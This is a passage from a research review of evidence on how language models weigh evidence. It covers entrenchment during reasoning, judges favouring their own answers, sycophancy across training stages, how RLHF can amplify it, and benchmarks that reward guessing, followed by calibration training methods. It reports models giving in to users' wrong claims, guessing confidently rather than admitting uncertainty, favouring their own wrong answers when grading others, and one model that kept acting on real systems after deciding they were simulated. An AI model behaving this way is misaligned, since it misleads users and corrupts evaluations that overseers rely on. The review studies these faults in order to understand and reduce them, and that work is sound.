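| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma 4, mixture-of-experts version | −1 | 31 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, run as a standard model | 94 | 25 |

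The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 comparisons, though in one of the 17 the gap was under one point. Model size did not predict the bias well. The larger Llama model had a bigger gap than the smaller one on rules with exceptions but a smaller gap on chains of categories. GPT-5.1 did worst on rules with exceptions, correctly revising its answer only 3.5% of the time when new evidence counted against it.

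Thinking almost eliminated the bias in Qwen3-32B. This is good evidence that thinking can help, because it compares the same model with and without thinking. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and it had a gap of 67 points on the rules and none on the chains. The study tested only these two reasoning set-ups, so it is hard to tell which result is typical.

Models often recognised that evidence weakened a conclusion even when they failed to revise their answer correctly. After each new fact about the rules, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. When the evidence went against the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly called it weakening 95% of the time but gave the right revised answer only 20% of the time. For the larger Llama model, the figures were 85% and 15%. But when they asked about the evidence before asking for the revised answer,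 most of the models they retested became much worse at labelling the evidence. The gap also grew from 67 to 82 points in Qwen3-32B without thinking, and from −1 to 26 in the mixture-of-experts Gemma.

The gap could come from difficulty with exceptions rather than favouritism. Supporting evidence leaves the right answer at "yes", while opposing evidence changes it. A model that always repeated its last answer would have a gap of 100 points, but so would one that couldn't work out exceptions. A fairer comparison would include cases where the model has answered "no" and new evidence should change its answer back to "yes". A model that was bad only at exceptions would do well on these cases, while one that kept its previous answers would fail them too.

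### Growing surer while reasoning

Reasoning can also entrench a belief with no new evidence from outside. A rational person can't predict which way their own belief will move, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measure. They had models reason step by step about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. They then fitted a line to the changes in belief:

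$$\text{change in belief} = M \times \text{starting belief} + c$$

For a rational reasoner, $M$ should be zero. If $M$ is 0.1 and a model starts at 80% on one claim and 30% on another, each reasoning step moves the first belief, on average, 5 percentage points further upwards than the second. $M$ was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for disputed opinions, so entrenchment was worst for disputed opinions, where nobody can check the answer. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly reduced entrenchment.

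More capable models seemed less prone to this bias in the two closest comparisons. With no special prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek V3, which shares its base model, in all three subjects (0.046 against 0.084 on average). Llama 4 Maverick also scored lower than the smaller Llama 4 Scout in all three. But two pairs of models are limited evidence, and He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically.

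Random error can't easily explain the positive scores. If the measured starting belief is too high by chance, the next measurement will tend to be lower, which pushes $M$ below zero. A bigger concern is that He and colleagues had GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimate how confident it sounded. A model that has already settled on a view may present it gradually, so the text sounds more confident as it goes on while the belief stays the same. All three negative scores also came from a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial view, which is odd. Still, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to produce worse forecasts, as measured by the Brier score, so the measure probably detects a real fault.

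### Judging one's own answers

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and a model that favours its own answers will distort the results. The usual measures of this preference are hard to interpret, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection and proposes comparing the scores a model gives its own answers with independent judgments of their quality.

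*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, without being told who wrote which. Models that were better at the tasks preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths solution over another and only one of the two was right, its own was right 97% of the time.

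When the other model was right and the judge had been wrong, however, more capable judges were more likely to choose their own answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. More capable judges can still make fewer bad judgments overall, because they are wrong less often to begin with. Suppose a weak model gets 60 questions out of 100 wrong and chooses its own answer in half of those cases. It will make 30 bad judgments. A strong model that gets 10 wrong and chooses its own answer 86% of the time will make about 9.

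The high rate also need not reflect self-preference. A strong model gets only the harder problems wrong, and if it works through one of them again it may well make the same mistake. It would then prefer the wrong answer no matter who had written it. An experimenter could isolate self-preference by giving the judge another model's solution with the same wrong answer and checking whether the judge favours it less often. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the error substantially, and models trained for long reasoning made it least, which suggests that the judges could detect at least some of these mistakes.

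On open-ended tasks, the link between capability and self-preference is less clear. *UDA* (2025) states that larger and more capable models often favour their own answers more, but the self-preference it measured ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the image-and-text models it tested. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o.

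### Strong systems on long tasks

Similar faults occur in longer and more realistic work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) documents a case of biased interpretation. Claude Mythos 5 was working on an exercise and had been told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the context, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said that the system was real in only about 1% of its steps, and it described the output as part of a simulation in 72%.

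These two percentages are not directly comparable, because Anthropic asked the separate copies whether the output looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. The original model also had good reason to expect a simulation, since its instructions had told it so. But enough evidence should still overturn a strong prior. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each sign doubles the odds that the internet is real, so together they move the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation to about 10 to 1 against.

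Mythos 5 moved the other way. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers soon after committing to a plan, but in about 15% some 180 steps later. The figure eventually fell close to zero, although the model kept encountering signs of a real system. It rose again to about 40% after software condensed the record of the run for the second time. The model's own earlier statements may have been sustaining its view, though the first condensation had no such effect.

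Capability doesn't explain the differences between Anthropic's models. An internal model of roughly equal ability spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, but later recognised its mistake. On a separate test, rates of biased reasoning have generally fallen across Anthropic's released models and were lowest in the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on such tests, though it is more capable than many of its predecessors.

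### Convictions and personas

All of these errors concern a guess, answer or plan that the model adopted during a task. Human myside bias is strongest for convictions that people already held, often as members of a group. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) describes how accepting a correction can feel like defecting from the group and risk exclusion. A language model has no comparable social position to lose, so the same behaviour in a model would need a different cause.

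Ordinary assistants don't reproduce human motivated reasoning in political experiments. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies that had pushed people either towards their party's position or towards accuracy. In one of them, people agreed with their party more when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. Pate and colleagues gave ten models the same materials without assigning them an identity. No model's opinions changed across conditions in a way that correlated strongly with the changes in people's opinions, even among the reasoning models. However, only three of the ten models gave enough usable answers in all four studies, and there is little reason to expect a model with no party affiliation to favour a party's position.

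Giving a model a persona changes this. Pate and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which personas biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked six models how far they endorsed media messages that used persuasion techniques. Models without a political persona generally did not endorse the messages, but endorsements became more polarised when the models were given left-wing or right-wing personas.

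A model given a partisan persona may only be predicting how a partisan would respond. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) measured how far personas changed their opinions after reading a briefing. Swapping the party label changed this shift by 0.38 points for personas with typically Democratic demographics and 0.13 points for those with typically Republican ones. The paper acknowledges that behaviour alone can't show whether the model is defending an assigned identity or repeating associations from its training text. If it is only imitating, a more capable model might show more myside bias in character because it imitates partisans better, without becoming less fair when it answers without a persona.

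Models can have political leanings without a persona. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that larger models leaned further to the left. But a leaning is a myside bias only if the model also judges opposing evidence more harshly, and models seem to give up political positions easily. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), they reversed their initial stance when the prompt contained arguments against it. People with strong convictions rarely do that, so in this respect the models' problem looks more like sycophancy than myside bias.

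## What training changes when capability is held fixed

Developers can make a language model much better calibrated by changing its training, with little change in its accuracy. Some errors therefore seem to persist because nothing in training penalises them, not because the model lacks ability. But training has also made some errors worse, and its corrections often work less well on new kinds of question.

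Finished models differ in too many ways for comparisons to isolate the effect of training, so the best evidence comes from giving the same base model several kinds of post-training, or from testing a model after each training stage.

### Swapping the example conversations

Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a model's biases come from its original training or from the example conversations used in post-training. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both the examples that had turned OLMo-7B into an assistant and those that had done the same for T5-11B. They repeated each pairing three times with different random seeds and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases.

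The base model affected the models' scores more than the training examples did. With each model's 32 scores treated as a point in space, the distance between two models was about 12% greater if they were built on different base models rather than the same one, but only about 4% greater if they were trained on different examples rather than the same ones. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared sets of examples showed the same pattern.

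Neither grouping is strong, however, and chance also affected the bias scores. When Itzhak and colleagues retrained each base model on its own original examples, the average scores correlated with the original assistant's at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5).

The biases were also not fully formed in the base models. On a scale from −1 to 1, belief bias on valid arguments was close to zero in both base models. After post-training, it was 0.50 in the T5 assistant and −0.32 in the OLMo one. Most models with swapped examples kept the direction typical of their base model, so the original training seems to leave a tendency that post-training brings out.

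This experiment leaves open whether post-training can remove a bias. Neither set of examples was meant to reduce bias, and the models weren't trained on human ratings or checkable rewards. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "original training" here includes those differences as well as the text they learned from.

### Sycophancy at each stage

Sycophancy seems to have at least two sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* followed five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the base model to the released assistant. It separately measured how sure a model was of its answer and how much a suggestion swayed it.

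Suppose a model prefers its own answer to a wrong answer, B, by odds of 8 to 1. If the suggestion "I think the answer is B" multiplies the odds of B by 4, the model still prefers its own answer by 2 to 1. A model that starts at 3 to 1 will switch to B, even though the suggestion changed its odds by the same factor.

Post-training made models much more confident in their answers, multiplying the preferred answer's log-odds lead by between 2 and 20. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The released models switched answers less often than their base models when the suggestion came before the answer, but mostly because they were more confident to begin with, which also makes their wrong answers harder to correct.

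Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. The comparison covered ten pairs of suggestions in each model family and dataset, and in 196 of the 200 cases the same suggestion had the larger effect in both the base model and the released model. Post-training often made these existing differences larger.

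Models learned to give in to objections during post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their right answers. The post-trained models abandoned more than half of the right answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of. When the reply named a wrong answer, they adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions.

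No single training stage explains this. In the Tülu 3 family, the version trained only on examples gave in most, and later training on preferences between answers lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage. All these results come from the first token of multiple-choice answers, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

### How human ratings amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on human ratings can make a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores without straying too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability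 of an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores.

Training can turn a small preference among raters into a large change in a model's behaviour. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and each endorsement scores 1 point more than each correction. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e$, or about 2.7, so the rate rises from 30% to 54%. With $\beta = 2$, it rises to 76%.

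If the model endorses the claim only 1% of the time at first, the rate rises to 3% with $\beta = 1$. Ratings that favour agreement do little harm when a model is almost certain to correct the user, and this is one way greater knowledge could protect it.

The scores don't always favour agreement, even if raters usually do. In the standard reward model, what counts is the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer it in nine comparisons out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average is

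$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

so the scores slightly favour correcting the user. Raters' strong dislike of a few terrible answers can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in all the others.

Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake, and generated 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Optimising for human ratings can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, which may be why preference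 training had opposite effects in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would keep the rate at 30%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which users and models often express indirectly.

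### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

A simpler possible cause of models' confident falsehoods is that most tests reward guessing, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 68 on average. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

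Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with a 20% chance of being right now loses 2.2 points on average, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. The honest model still scores 60, but the guesser scores $68 - 3 \times 32 = -28$.

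OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no knowable answer, but that any model can decline to answer them. However, when answers are graded only as right or wrong, even an excellent model scores better by guessing than by declining when it doesn't know the answer.

Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that a base model will be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for these dates, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward that answer.

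This argument about incentives assumes that developers train or select models for high benchmark scores. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models and found that telling a finished model about the penalty is not enough to change its behaviour. Inviting models to reply "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that invitation, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

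Moon also told models how likely a particular answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, they averaged 0.04, so poor self-knowledge was not their only problem. These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues later tested declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

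### Damaging and repairing calibration

Post-training can make a model's calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training reduced this calibration. Moon found that in the four open models, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 percentage points higher after preference training than before.

The lost calibration may be fairly easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Changing it cannot add information about which answers are right, so the models must still have had that information.

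The clearest test of whether training decides calibration comes from Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*. They trained copies of the same model on the same maths problems and varied the reward. One copy earned a reward only for right answers. Another also lost reward according to the Brier score of its stated confidence. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ for the stated confidence, that reward is

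$$z - (c - z)^2$$

As with any Brier penalty, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is $p$, its average reward is $p^2$, so it also gains by becoming more accurate. Without the separate reward for right answers, it could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

CALIBER asks the model for its confidence twice. Before thinking, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the ideal estimate is 75%. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, ideally 100% if it is and 0% if it isn't. The table shows results for the second estimate on new maths problems. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong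 ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before this training | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Right answers only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 |
| 30 billion parameters, before this training | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 |
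| Right answers only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Rewarding only right answers made the larger model 8 percentage points more accurate but left its confidence almost useless for spotting mistakes. Adding the Brier score to the reward fixed most of the problem with confidence and lowered accuracy by less than a point. CALIBER lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. These models became more accurate without becoming better calibrated until the reward included calibration, which is strong evidence against the idea that greater capability brings calibration no matter how developers train for that capability.

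The calibration figures probably overstate slightly how well calibrated the models are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to decide which saved version of each model to report. Training on right answers alone doesn't always destroy discrimination. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, it raised AUROC on maths slightly, from 0.72 to 0.73.

That experiment comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which identifies a reason why rewards for good calibration sometimes achieve little. Before such training, the three reasoning models examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, so if a model almost never states 30% confidence, training will rarely reinforce it, even when it would have earned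 a higher reward.

Their solution, CalibSFT, first teaches the model by example to use the whole range of confidence. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 attempts succeed, the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The average target is still 40%, the model's success rate. The model learns reasoning only from the right answers, but learns confidence from both right and wrong ones.

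Wang and colleagues then applied five existing reinforcement learning methods with and without CalibSFT as a first step. On average, CalibSFT reduced calibration error on maths from 0.18 to 0.13 and raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, so better calibration need not reduce accuracy.

### Whether corrections carry over

Calibration learned on maths problems partly carries over to other subjects. On general knowledge and reasoning questions, CalibSFT reduced the five methods' average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.18, but raised AUROC only from 0.67 to 0.70. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT nearly halved the calibration error on these questions but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident overall, but its confidence levels were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

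CALIBER shows a similar limit. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.609 after training on right answers alone. But its AUROC was 0.585, almost the same as before any of this training. On a set of obscure factual questions, which both models answered correctly only about 5% of the time, their stated confidence was still off by 30 and 40 percentage points.

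A model's trained decisions about when to answer carry over to new conditions less well than its stated confidence does. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not seen in training. Adding one line to the prompt stopped it abstaining. Moon then tried having a program withhold any answer whose estimated probability of being right was below the threshold, which guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. But when Moon adjusted the probabilities using one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the program scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the models did when simply invited to abstain.

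### When a correction causes a new error

Training a model not to give in to users can also make it ignore good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in two situations. In the first, the model has answered correctly and the user suggests a wrong answer without giving a reason, so the model should keep its answer. In the second, the model has answered incorrectly and then receives a reference note supporting the right answer, so it should change its answer.

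One experiment trained four models to keep their right answers under pressure. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often when given evidence. Its accuracy on the original questions also fell by 7 points, so its capability was not held entirely fixed. Across the four models and four sets of questions, the training reduced giving in for 12 of the 16 combinations, and in 9 of those 12 the model became worse at using at least one form of evidence.

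Training does not always cause this trade-off. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama 3.1 better in both situations. Training it on both at once also removed most of the damage on the fact-checking questions, where it gave in 26 points less often and used evidence slightly better than before. But even with joint training, 7 of the 16 combinations failed to improve on both counts. Qwen3-8B, which had been the most resistant to pressure, gave in more often on every set of questions after training intended to make it give in less.

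Part of the reason may be that models use many of the same neurons for both behaviours. On a set of common misconceptions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were the same. If a model simply learns to keep its answers, it will keep the wrong ones too, but a study that measured only sycophancy would show an improvement.

### Rewards without an answer key

CALIBER and CalibSFT both need a way to mark each answer right or wrong. Many of the questions on which models judge evidence worst, such as disputed opinions and personal advice, have no answer key. Human ratings can be used instead, but they can also reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people may prefer answers that share their own misconceptions. Having someone else rate the answers might help, though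 they did not test this.

They think their results support replacing some human ratings with explicit rules or with feedback from other models. This would avoid the raters' biases but could introduce new ones. In the self-preference experiments, for example, capable judges that had got a question wrong often chose their own answer over a correct one.

Developers could also reward consistency, since a program can check whether two probabilities sum to 1 without needing the correct answer. Kim and colleagues' training against drifting probabilities worked similarly and did not reduce accuracy. However, a model could earn this reward by answering 50% to everything, so developers would also have to reward it for responding to relevant evidence, and someone would have to decide which evidence is relevant.

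Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. A developer could train a model on its Brier score for elections, prices or the results of experiments, and hope that it learns to weigh evidence better on questions that never resolve too. The experiments with CALIBER and CalibSFT suggest that such a model would become less overconfident in general, but they give less reason to expect it to know which of its opinions to doubt.
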